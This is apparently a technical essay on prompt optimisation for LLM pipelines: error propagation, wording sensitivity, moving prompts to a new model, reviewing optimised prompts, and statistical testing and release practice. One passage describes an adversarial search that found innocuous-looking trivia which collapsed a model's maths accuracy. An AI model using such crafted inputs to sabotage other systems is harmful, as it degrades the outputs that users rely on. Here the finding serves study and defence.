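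Mistakes can make later steps less reliable too. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple approximation for errors that stay in the text a model reads:

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1},$$

where $q_t$ is the failure rate at step $t$, $\bar{q}$ is the rate when everything before it is correct, and $c$ is the strength of the effect. With $\bar{q} = 5\%$ and $c = 0.2$, the fifth step would fail about 10% of the time. The share of flawless runs would stay at 77%, since the extra failures occur in runs that have already gone wrong, but those runs would become harder to rescue. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and didn't fit it to data.

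Studies of error repair seem to disagree about whether early or late errors matter more. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers into a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems. This lowered accuracy by 14.64% at the second step and by 51.69% at the last, so the model often recovered from early mistakes. But *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that most of the failures its pipelines couldn't recover from began with a bad plan in the first step.

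The likely explanation is the information available to the later steps. The mathematics experiment used a single chain of reasoning, so every step had access to the original problem. A pipeline module receives only what the program passes to it. Module 2 may detect that the passages concern the wrong astronomer, but only because it also receives the question, and it has no way to search again.

Errors also become harder to catch as they pass through a pipeline. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that, in a pipeline handling financial figures, 24.6% of invented facts escaped detection at the first boundary between stages and 89.3% at the last. An invented figure probably looks more credible once a later module has put it into polished prose. The rates may differ in other fields, but they are a reason to check the query and the passages rather than rely on one final review.

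A module's success rate can vary between tasks rather than staying at the assumed 95%. In the planning experiments, GPT-4o introduced an error in 11% of cases on one benchmark and 40% on another. To predict a pipeline's reliability, a developer needs each module's success rate on the inputs it receives in that pipeline, and multiplying rates from separate tests does not give those rates.

### Reworded and unusual inputs

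Older models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. Some of the sensitivity measured in such studies comes from the scoring. If the expected answer is "1889", a strict comparison marks "He was born in 1889" wrong, so a rewording that makes the model answer in full sentences looks like a large loss of ability.

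*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested this explanation with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less between templates when a language model judged the answers than when they were scored by rigid matching. The paper concludes that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

That conclusion goes too far for pipelines in which code reads a module's output, because a correct answer in an unexpected form can still stop the program. The artefact also doesn't explain all of the variation. When *Brittlebench* (2026) changed individual words in the input or added surrounding text, Claude Opus 4.5's scores fell about as much as those of open models, although padding the prompt barely affected Claude. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites earlier work in which judge-based scores were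 especially vulnerable to rewording on complex reasoning tasks.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording is only the run-to-run variation described above. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured both effects for GPT-4o mini at temperature zero. Exact repeats gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and slightly altered inputs did so in about 57%. Testing only altered inputs would have made the whole 57% look like an effect of wording.

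Average sensitivity can also hide a severe worst case. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score. The search found an instruction padded with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems from 76% to 10%. The task and the required answer format hadn't changed. Most responses ended with the words "final answer" in angle brackets, copied from the format instruction, instead of a number.

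It is still unclear whether optimisation makes a pipeline more or less sensitive to such changes, because no published study appears to have measured the same pipeline's sensitivity before and after an ordinary optimisation run. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) selects prompts that should, in theory, tolerate larger changes to the input, but leaves a full comparison with other methods to later work.

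Optimisation may make a pipeline more or less tolerant of unusual input. An optimised prompt that states the output format precisely should keep the format steady when users phrase things oddly, but demonstrations and rules drawn from a few dozen tidy examples may cause the model to mishandle a question with spelling mistakes or two requests in one. Optimisation selects for tolerance of such inputs only if the validation set contains them.

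The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is better. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised single prompts for chess puzzles and then had the models play from ordinary opening positions. The best optimiser raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's puzzle accuracy from 26.3% to 33.9% on average. In games, the model's moves were worse than a chess engine's choices by an average of 56.0 hundredths of a pawn before optimisation and 52.7 after, a small improvement that could be noise. Two other models also showed no significant improvement in play.

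### Moving the prompts to another model

Developers can't avoid changing models for long. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has more than a dozen products built on language models and is forced to migrate roughly every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that another company took a couple of months to adapt its prompts the first time and a couple of weeks once it had a procedure. The practical question is how much of its value an optimised prompt keeps on a new model.

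In the most encouraging result, Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts with GEPA on Qwen3 8B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. The average score rose from 53.03 with the original prompts to 62.03, compared with 65.22 when GEPA optimised the prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The Qwen3 prompts therefore achieved about three-quarters of the gain from optimising directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. On average, they also scored higher than prompts optimised on that model with MIPROv2, TextGrad or Trace.

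| Task | Gain with prompts from Qwen3 8B | Gain with prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| IFBench | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| HoVer | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| PUPA | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 9.0 | 12.2 |

HotPotQA accounts for about half of the transferred gain. Without it, the average gain would be 5.3 points for the borrowed prompts and 8.4 for the native ones. The two mathematics tasks kept the least of the gain, while on HoVer the borrowed prompts scored higher than the native ones. These results come from one pair of models, with one score per task.

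Results are less favourable in tests with more models, although these tests mostly use single prompts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found an average gain of 3.5 points when a model used advice distilled from its own reasoning, and 1.3 points when the advice came from another model.

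In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues tried 49 transfers of prompts between different models. Scores rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt's success on its original model did not predict how well it would work on others. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. A prompt from Jev 1.13, a much weaker system that only chooses among legal moves, improved all seven of the others.

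An update within one model family can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept two prompts for grading search results fixed while it swapped model versions. It counted a regression whenever the old model's grade matched the human grade and the new model's didn't. With one prompt, the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of 2.3%. The other prompt produced much higher rates across updates in nearly every model family, so the regression rate depends on the prompt as well as the update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates could raise average accuracy while making some previously correct answers wrong, and that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, identified those answers across all tasks.

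These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose optimisation raises an old model's score from 60 to 70, and a new model scores 75 with the plain prompts and 76 with the optimised ones. The pipeline has improved and the optimised prompts still help, but they now add 1 point instead of 10. This would look like a success in a study that reports only the final score, and like a failure in one that reports how much the prompts add. The coin-flip study's reversals between Haiku and Nova Lite are a different kind of result, because each model there had its own optimisation run.

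How well a prompt transfers between models probably depends on its content too. GEPA's HotPotQA prompt describes what the first search tends to miss. This is a fact about the task, so it is useful to any model that can follow the advice. A prompt that corrects one model's habit of answering too briefly may make a wordier model's answers too long. *Surrogate Fidelity* explains its poor results by saying that prompts adapted to one model's failures don't generally fix another's. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the least text that still worked on a given model. The most compressed prompts transferred worst, perhaps because they left out things that only the original model could fill in.

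HotPotQA also left much room for improvement, as GPT-4.1 Mini started at 38%. The GEPA test transferred prompts from a weaker model to a stronger one. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models helped larger ones but prompts from large models did not help smaller ones, though their own results fit that pattern in only a few cases. No experiment has yet separated these explanations, for instance by transferring the task advice and the model-specific corrections in separate prompts.

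If module 2's prompt includes instructions that compensate for module 1's usual mistakes, those instructions may become useless or harmful when a new model makes different mistakes. Single-prompt tests can't reveal this problem. The GEPA test replaced the model in every module at once, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer upgrades only one module to save money.

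## What people can learn from reading optimised prompts

Optimised prompts are ordinary text, so people can read everything the optimiser changed. For example, a developer who suspects that module 2's prompt contains corrections for module 1's old mistakes can check by reading it. It is less clear how much of the pipeline's behaviour people can predict from that text.

### What the text records

GEPA's prompt for the second search on HotPotQA illustrates how much an optimised prompt can contain. The table shows three short excerpts from the GPT-4.1 Mini version next to the one-line starting prompt.

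| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt, complete | "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." |
| GEPA, on the purpose of the query | "retrieve documents not found in first hop but necessary to answer the question" |
| GEPA, on a common mistake | "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1." |
| GEPA, on a summary about a song | "the question asks for the album, target album-level documents" |

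The new prompt includes the claim that the first search tends to cover only one of the things the question depends on. A developer can check that claim against the traces, reuse it in another pipeline or change the search code to address it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and leaves no text in which a reader could find something like the advice about albums. Agrawal and colleagues ran their GRPO comparison with LoRA, which changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. At their setting of rank 16, the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix consists of 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, and a model has many such matrices.

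A module computes $y = f(x; \pi, \theta)$, so its output $y$ depends on the model's weights $\theta$ as well as the input $x$ and the prompt $\pi$. Prompt optimisation changes only $\pi$, so people can read every change, but they can't read the weights that help determine its effect.

GEPA also records each new candidate's parent. Agrawal and colleagues print this ancestry for the prompt that removes private details in PUPA.

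| Candidate | Validation score | What the rewrite added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.26 | (two-sentence starting prompt) |
| 2 | 90.99 | Rules for replacing names, dates, places and links |
| 4 | 94.44 | Advice on fictional characters, course codes and companies |
| 5 | 94.67 | Advice on business emails and client names |
| 11 | Highest in the run | Rules for internal system names, with names apparently copied from example queries |

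The last row is a good reason to read prompts. The final privacy prompt includes a person's full name as an example of what to remove, so the pipeline now sends that name to the trusted model with every request. The metric wouldn't penalise this, because it measures whether the current user's details appear in the text sent to the outside model. A reviewer would notice the name in seconds, but it would be much harder to find if fine-tuning had stored it in the weights.

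The record is less useful for explaining scores. The prompt grew from two sentences to more than a page between candidates 0 and 2, so readers can't attribute the 8.7-point gain to any particular rule. Candidate 5 scored 0.23 points higher than candidate 4 on 111 validation requests, which is too small a difference to show that the new advice helped.

Mitra and Mahmud made changes easier to follow by dividing every prompt into the same five sections, such as "Constraints" and "Output Format". Their optimiser changed an average of 4.3 sections in the first round and 1.3 in later rounds. But a reader who knows which sections changed still can't tell which answers will change. On a set of legal questions about hearsay, the final prompt for GPT-4o mini corrected 8 of the 49 test answers and broke 9 others, so 17 outcomes changed even though the number of correct answers fell by only one. Some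 of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since re-running an unchanged prompt also changed outcomes.

In a small follow-up experiment, Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser a list of the answers its last edit had fixed or broken. An average of 3.1 training answers changed per round with the list, compared with 5.2 without it. Test accuracy fell by more than 5 points in both cases. A reviewer can use such a list to see which answers an edit changed, which they can't learn from comparing the two prompts, but the list didn't lead this optimiser to better prompts.

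### Harmless text with a large effect

GEPA's reversed search added trivia to a prompt and cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME score from 76% to 10%. This is the clearest evidence that people can read a prompt without being able to predict its effect. The search had to keep all the information needed for the task and could not contradict it. It developed the prompt on problems from 2022 to 2024, and the damage carried over when the prompt was tested on the 30 problems from 2025, five times each.

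Apart from small changes of wording, the two prompts differ only in the added trivia. The trivia makes the model end most responses with the placeholder from the format instruction, but a reviewer comparing the prompts would find little to object to and would expect the trivia only to waste a few tokens.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to an interaction between the trivia and the strict format instruction, because the format instruction did no such harm in the original prompt. They reached this explanation by reading the responses, and they report no test of other trivia or another format. They also don't explain why a fact about dolphins would make a model copy a placeholder. Their explanation therefore wouldn't help a reviewer decide whether another odd sentence in a prompt is dangerous.

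This result shows what a search for harmful prompts can find. An ordinary optimiser would reject this prompt because the validation score would collapse. A more realistic risk is a sentence that does no harm on the validation examples but causes errors on a kind of input they don't include. The drop in score also overstates how badly the model reasoned, because the model may have solved many of the problems before ending with the placeholder. In a pipeline this hardly matters, since the next module may receive only the placeholder.

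### Looking for patterns in edits

Even if reviewers can't predict the effect of a single sentence, they might learn which kinds of edit usually help. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* looked for such patterns in 2,095 prompt revisions by DSPy's MIPROv2, with a partial check on 17,708 more by TextGrad and GEPA. The revisions came from 11 benchmarks in five groups, such as mathematics and logic. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity and irrelevant content, and a separate program searched the added text for fixed phrases.

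For each feature and group of tasks, the analysis estimated

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{i \in B} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i \in B} w_i}.$$

Here $Y_i$ is the change in accuracy after revision $i$, $A$ is the set of revisions that increased the feature, and $B$ is the set of those that didn't. The result is the weighted average change in $A$ minus the weighted average change in $B$. The weight $w_i$ is larger for revisions that were unusual given the old prompt. Without the weights, an edit that optimisers mostly make to failing prompts could look good or bad because of those prompts.

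Of the 60 tests of GPT-4o's ratings, 11 were significant at the usual level, where chance alone would produce about three. Two of the 11 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, as did two of the 15 tests of phrases.

| What the revision added | Tasks | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or badly organised material | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| More encouragement to monitor its own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
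| Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

The third result is the most surprising, because one of the sentences behind it asks the model to "articulate the reasoning process clearly", which most reviewers would approve. But the evidence comes mainly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the difference before adjustment was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. The models also started at about 97% on the mathematics tasks, so an edit could lower their scores much more than it could raise them.

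The other findings have problems too. The paper describes the sequential group as two datasets in one place and as one dataset in another. It also uses simple text measures to support GPT-4o's ratings, but one measure and its matching rating had opposite results. On sequential tasks, revisions rated as adding irrelevant material did 6.0 points worse, while revisions that added words did 9.7 points better. Both can be true if most of the extra words were useful, but then the word count isn't evidence that the rating is right.

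Optimisers often make several changes in one revision, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of any single phrase. It also didn't test whether the patterns predict the outcome of new edits. A reviewer can still reasonably use the patterns to decide which sentences to try deleting first.

### From strings of tokens to fluent prompts

Early prompt optimisers often produced little that people could read. According to the history in *Why Prompt Optimization Works*, some learned "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of words. Others searched over individual tokens. Such a search can select a string of unrelated words over a sentence if the string scores higher.

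Three later studies, all from 2022 and cited in the same history, cast doubt on readable prompts as well. Webson and Pavlick found that models could be insensitive to what an instruction meant. Min and colleagues found that the format of demonstrations, their range of inputs and the set of possible answers mattered more than whether each input was paired with the correct answer. Lu and colleagues found that reordering the demonstrations could change accuracy by up to 30 points. With the models of that time, a reviewer who checked whether each demonstration was correct might have been checking something that had little influence on the output.

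Models have since become better at following instructions, and optimisers now use language models to write the candidates. Agrawal and colleagues note that earlier optimised instructions improved scores mainly because they contained what were in effect examples of the task, whereas GEPA's prompts often state directly how to do it. That gives readers a better chance of understanding why a prompt works.

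Being able to read an optimised prompt doesn't guarantee that people will learn why it works. The optimiser selects prompts by score, and the text is fluent because a language model wrote it. MIPRO's winning instruction about the GDP of a physicist's native country was also grammatical English. A prompt can explain the task sensibly but score well because of something else, such as a formatting rule further down. The direct way to test whether a passage matters is to delete it and score the pipeline again, as Biddulph and Carroll did with exploitative instructions.

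### What a reviewer can check in 2,000 tokens

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain several demonstrations. The paper's two figures for the overall difference don't agree. It describes GEPA's prompts as "around 33% shorter" in one place and less than 33% of the size in another. Chen counted tokens in a repeat of the GPT-4.1 Mini runs and found a much smaller difference.

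| Task | Plain sampling | GEPA | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2025 | 227 | 1,330 | 748 |
| LiveBench-Math | 337 | 984 | 950 |
| HoVer | 460 | 2,309 | 2,922 |
| HotPotQA | 591 | 2,105 | 2,521 |
| IFBench | 259 | 1,254 | 1,893 |
| PUPA | 270 | 1,180 | 1,978 |
| Average | 357 | 1,527 | 1,835 |

GEPA's prompts were 17% shorter than MIPROv2's on average, but longer on both mathematics tasks. They were more than four times as long as the prompts from plain sampling, which matched GEPA's average score on this model. A good score therefore doesn't always require a long prompt, although GEPA did better than plain sampling on HotPotQA and LiveBench-Math.

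Length is only a rough guide to how hard a prompt is to review. A demonstration takes up more space than a rule, but a reviewer can check its answer against the known correct one. It doesn't state what the model should learn to do on other inputs. A rule does state the intended behaviour, but the model may not follow it.

The longest GEPA prompts in the table are about 1,700 words long and take seven or eight minutes to read. Checking whether the rules are consistent takes longer, because forty rules form 780 pairs, any of which might conflict.

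Optimised prompts can contain contradictory rules. GEPA with merging wrote one such prompt for the answer module of the HotPotQA pipeline on Qwen3 8B. One rule allows the model to fill gaps with specialised knowledge, such as the Medici family tree, while another forbids "external knowledge beyond what is explicitly provided". A careful reviewer would find the contradiction but couldn't tell from the text which rule the model follows. The pipeline's prompts, including this one, gave the highest HotPotQA score of any method on that model, so deleting either rule might improve the pipeline, do nothing or make it worse.

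Reading works best for finding faults that are visible in the text, such as private data, copied examples, contradictions and instructions the developer would never approve. Software can help find copied text. Mitra and Mahmud searched 19 final prompts for any run of eight words that also appeared in the benchmark examples. They found none in 16 prompts and only stock phrases in the other three. Their optimiser had instructions not to reuse the examples, and the search can't detect paraphrases. The same search would probably have caught much of the answer key that GEPA copied into the research agent's prompts.

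Reviewers are less likely to notice what a prompt leaves out. They need to know the task well enough to think of a missing rule, and a long, detailed prompt can seem complete.

### Messages between modules

In a pipeline, people can also read the queries, summaries and notes that modules pass to one another. These messages may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of how the system reached its answer if the metric scores only the final answer, because optimisation then favours complete and accurate messages only when they improve the score.

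The Palomar question shows how a message can lead to the right answer while omitting a fact on which the answer depends. Edwin Hubble, born in 1889, discovered Palomar 4. Suppose module 1 produces his name from its training and searches for "Edwin Hubble year of birth". Module 2 finds 1889 in the passages and gets full marks, but nothing in the trace establishes that Hubble discovered Palomar 4. If module 1 had produced the wrong astronomer's name, the trace would look just as orderly.

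In the HotPotQA prompts that Agrawal and colleagues print, optimised modules move away from their stated roles. The answer module started with a prompt to answer from the question and two summaries. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini includes instructions to treat the summaries as "primary but not sole evidence" and to prefer the model's own knowledge when a summary gives a doubtful date. This may well raise accuracy, because summaries contain mistakes. But someone checking an answer against the summaries can no longer assume it came from them.

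The same prompt describes the two summaries as "independently generated" and gives them more weight when they agree, but they appear not to be independent. The second summariser receives a text called `context`, which in the printed demonstration looks like the first summary. An error in the first summary could therefore reappear in the second, and the answer module would treat the repetition as confirmation. To catch this, a reviewer needs to read the pipeline's code alongside the prompts.

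MIPROv2 can change a role through its demonstrations. Its instruction for the first summariser asks for a summary "grounded in the evidence provided". The demonstration below it concerns the architectural style of a church in Bologna, and its summary states that the style originated in Florence. None of the passages mentions Florence, so the model supplied that fact from memory. The trace passed the metric because the fact is correct, and the prompt now includes an example of adding outside facts, which its instruction rules out.

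Optimisation can also make messages more useful to people. GEPA's prompt for the first summariser includes instructions to name the passage behind each fact, hint at what is still missing and avoid giving a final answer. Those details help the next search and help a person check the summary. GEPA left the second summariser's one-line prompt unchanged, but that module may still behave differently because it now receives different summaries and passages.

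These examples come from printed prompts, which show what the modules were asked to do, not how often they did it. No published study seems to have measured the accuracy of a pipeline's intermediate messages before and after optimisation. The closest behavioural evidence is the experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, where optimised teams succeeded without relying on the channel for requesting information. A developer can test a module's summaries by changing facts in them and seeing whether the answers change. If the answers rarely change, the summaries aren't a reliable guide to how the module reached them.

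### Supervising steps instead of outcomes

One response is to train and judge each step separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post explaining the approach of Ought, which was building the AI research assistant Elicit. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly, whereas an outcome-based system learns from the final result.

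"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" proposes answering questions with separate models that write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and summarise long answers, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback. It places systems that learn their queries from ratings of the final answer between process-based and outcome-based systems. A pipeline optimised by MIPRO or GEPA also belongs in between, because a developer chooses the steps but the optimiser chooses the prompts based on the final score.

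The first argument for supervising steps is that some tasks have no outcome to learn from. Nobody can score a 30-year forecast today, but an expert can judge whether a literature search included the right studies and whether the summary reported them fairly. The second argument is that a system trained without a final score is less likely to learn to exploit the score's flaws.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that training on the final result "messes with the meaning of the components". Their example is DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, in which one network looks like a model of how the game develops. Because training adjusted all the networks together to win games, that network need not represent the game in a way people could interpret. Likewise, a module called "summarise" may produce whatever text helps the answer module.

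The argument applies less strongly to prompt optimisation than to MuZero. MuZero's networks exchange lists of numbers, and training can freely change what those numbers mean. Prompt optimisers don't change the weights and try relatively few candidate prompts, so modules usually continue to exchange ordinary language. The more likely problem, as the Florence summary shows, is that people understand a message but misjudge its source.

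Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better than supervising steps on any single metric. They add that in vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole outperformed systems built from separate steps. Supervising steps also takes more labour. GEPA's HotPotQA runs used 150 training examples, each with one known answer. Judging all four modules on every example would take 600 judgements, and a developer who redesigned the pipeline would have to collect many of them again.

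People can also misjudge steps. For example, a reviewer may prefer a complete, well-phrased search query to a list of keywords that finds better passages. An optimiser that learns from such preferences can exploit them like any other metric. One objection in the discussion of Ought's post is that people might do better to use their limited time to specify the desired outcome more precisely. This objection is persuasive for tasks with clear answers, such as HotPotQA, but weaker where nobody can check the outcome or where reviewers need the steps as evidence.

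Developers can optimise prompts for the final score and also check the intermediate steps, but to keep those steps meaningful, they have to let the check reject a candidate that scores well. On HotPotQA, GEPA receives feedback on the documents missing after each search, but it uses this only to write new prompts, which it keeps or discards by their final score. The local rewards in *Optimas* don't hold a module to its intended role either, because they are designed to track the final result. Suppose one candidate answers 69% of questions correctly, but the passages support only 80% of its summaries. Another answers 66% correctly, and the passages support 98% of its summaries. Choosing the second lowers accuracy by three points but gives reviewers summaries they can use as evidence.

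## Testing, approving and monitoring optimised pipelines

After an optimiser returns a candidate, the developer has to decide whether it should replace the version people are using. Suppose the two-module pipeline answers 10,000 questions a day, and GEPA has written new prompts for both modules. The old version stays in service while the developer tests the new one.

### Freezing the version and repeating the search

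Before testing, the developer freezes everything that affects the output, including both prompts, the model version, its temperature and reasoning settings, the search index and the DSPy release, whose adapter builds the final prompt string. Otherwise the test may cover a combination that never goes into service. Freezing can't stop a provider from changing a model without changing its name, and it doesn't make repeated runs identical.

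In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents optimise other agents in 105 runs and enforced two useful rules. Their software saved a snapshot of the code after every edit, so they could trace each score to an exact version, and it blocked the optimiser's access to the test data.

The developer then repeats the optimisation with several seeds to see whether the first result was typical. If all five runs gain between 4 and 7 points on validation, the optimiser probably suits the task. If one gains 9 points and the other four gain nothing, the first result may have been luck. Repetition does not reveal faults that the runs share, because a flawed metric or a mislabelled example can skew all five in the same way. The developer picks one of the five versions by validation score before using the test set.

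### How many examples the test needs

The old and new versions now answer the same unused test questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the new version gets right, and $c$ the share that only the old version gets right. The versions disagree on a share $\psi = b + c$, and the new version's gain is $d = b - c$. The number of questions needed to detect that gain is about

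$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

For a test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$. For 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real, $z_\beta = 0.84$. If the versions disagree on 10% of questions and the true gain is 3 points, then

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.10} + 0.84\sqrt{0.10 - 0.0009}\right)^2}{0.0009} \approx 870.$$

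In a typical test of that size, the new version would correctly answer about 57 questions that the old version got wrong, and would get about 30 wrong that the old version answered correctly. The table gives the requirement for other cases.

| Share of questions on which the versions disagree | To detect 1 point | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,850 | 870 | 310 |
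| 20% | 15,700 | 1,740 | 630 |

Testing both versions on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If each version answered its own random sample, distinguishing 63% accuracy from 60% would take about 4,100 questions per version.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equally good. This matters when the new version is cheaper and the developer only wants to know that it isn't much worse. If the two versions are in fact equally good and disagree on 10% of questions, the test needs about 1,550 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss at the one-sided 5% level.

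Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. The developer can measure this by running the old version twice and counting the questions where the two runs give different answers. Averaging several runs per question reduces the noise.

Testing a pipeline on fresh questions avoids the winner's curse, but it doesn't correct a flawed metric and often misses rare failures. If a fault affects one question in 1,000, there is a 42% chance that none of the 870 test questions will trigger it.

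### Finding what the new version breaks

The score for the whole pipeline doesn't show which module caused a change. To test module 1, the developer can record which articles answer 200 of the questions and count how often the search finds those articles. For module 2, the developer can supply fixed passages, including some about the wrong person, and check whether it declines to answer from those. Running all four pairings of old and new prompts shows whether the new prompts work only with each other. The developer still needs to test the whole pipeline, because the fixed passages may differ from the ones the new queries fetch.

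Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) warns that the company's optimiser runs an agent's tools during evaluation, so a run can alter connected systems even if nobody releases a candidate. To avoid damage, a pipeline that changes orders or sends emails should use test copies of those systems during evaluation.

After the tests, the developer reads the 30 broken questions. Suppose 12 of them ask for a date of birth, although such questions make up 5% of the test. By chance, one or two of the 30 would be of this kind, so the new prompts have probably made the pipeline worse at these questions while improving its average. The developer should confirm this on new questions about dates of birth, because anyone who checks 30 failures for enough patterns will find one by chance.

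Developers put cases that must keep working into a *regression suite*, a set of tests they run on every new version. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* gives an example in which an agent approves a $4,800 trip without checking the department's budget. After the developer adds a rule about cost thresholds, the agent handles that case correctly but starts to escalate emergency trips that it used to approve. A suite that included emergency trips would catch this mistake.

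Because outputs vary, passing once isn't enough for a critical case. A case that fails 10% of the time will pass a single test 90% of the time, but will pass 20 in a row only about 12% of the time. The suite also can't detect faults on inputs it doesn't cover. Microsoft reports that some fixes passed the evaluation but caused failures on such inputs, and cites this as the reason for requiring human review.

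The reviewer needs to see the old and new prompts, the examples that the change fixed or broke, and the change in cost. Reading the prompts catches visible faults but seldom shows how behaviour will change. Human review accomplishes little unless the reviewer has the authority to reject a version that scores well.

### Releasing gradually and keeping a way back

In a *canary release*, the developer sends a small share of live traffic to the new version. If that share were 5% of 10,000 daily questions, the new version would answer 500 a day. A fault that affects one question in 1,000 would then have a 39% chance of appearing at least once on the first day and a 97% chance within a week.

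A canary release is better at catching crashes, slow responses, rising costs and unusual requests than plausible wrong answers, because live questions come without known answers and a user who gets the wrong year of birth may believe it. Developers can instead run the new version on copies of live questions without showing users its answers, which lets reviewers compare both versions on the same inputs.

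Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents, didn't originally offer gradual release for optimised versions. Microsoft said that a new version replaced the old one completely, and that the company was building a way to split traffic between them. In a November guide to the whole release process, Microsoft (2026) still left canary routing to the team that owns the application.

The developer also needs a quick way to restore the old version. Saving the old prompts is not enough if the provider has withdrawn the model or someone has rebuilt the search index. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some teams keep older models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an existing workflow. Restoring the old version prevents further errors, but it can't recall an email or correct an answer that a user has already acted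 on.

### Why a test set wears out

Suppose the developer optimises the pipeline again every month and uses the same 870 questions to approve each version. Every decision favours versions that happen to suit those questions. If 12 versions are equally good and any two of them disagree on 10% of questions, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high. With 50 questions, it would be about 5 points too high.

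Comparing scores makes a large test set unreliable only slowly. Reading and fixing its failures does so much faster, because the next prompts may contain advice for those exact questions. Automatically rerunning the optimiser until a version passes also makes the test less reliable. A version with no real advantage has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better in one test, so the chance that at least one such version passes in 12 independent attempts is about 26%.

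New questions wouldn't prevent the first mistaken approval, but they would probably expose it the next month. A version that scored well by luck would keep its high score on the old questions. The developer can limit how much reuse weakens the test by reserving one test set for major releases, recording each use and regularly replacing the set with newly labelled questions from live traffic. Questions whose failures someone has studied can move to the regression suite, where repeated use does less harm because the suite checks that known cases still work rather than estimating accuracy.

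### Continuous optimisation from live traffic

If a pipeline is optimised only before release, the version people test stays in service until the next approval. Continuous optimisation uses live traffic to generate candidate versions, so it can respond when users start asking different questions. But if those versions go live automatically, the running pipeline can drift from the one people approved.

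A pipeline can gradually get worse even when every update passes a test. If the rule accepts a new version that loses no more than one point against the current one, ten updates could leave the pipeline ten points worse than the version people approved. Comparing every candidate with both the current version and the last version that people fully tested prevents this.

In the process that Microsoft describes, a schedule or an alert starts each cycle. The software samples recent traces and people check the labels. Foundry's Agent Optimizer then searches for better instructions, tool descriptions and models. Before release, an engineer reviews the proposed change, and it must pass a held-out regression suite. The optimiser doesn't train on the suite, but because every release decision uses it, its results still become less reliable over time.

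When a score falls, Microsoft advises checking whether the agent is the cause before starting an optimisation run. A tool may be faulty, users may be making a new kind of request, or someone may have changed the judge's prompt. In that last case, the optimiser would rewrite a pipeline whose behaviour hadn't changed.

A newer Foundry feature turns recurring problems in recorded conversations into scenarios for a simulated user. It first replays them on the unchanged agent, because a problem that no longer occurs could otherwise be counted as fixed by the optimiser. When there are too few conversations for separate training and validation groups, the feature can use the same replayed failures for both. Microsoft warns that the result then isn't evidence that the fix works on unseen conversations.

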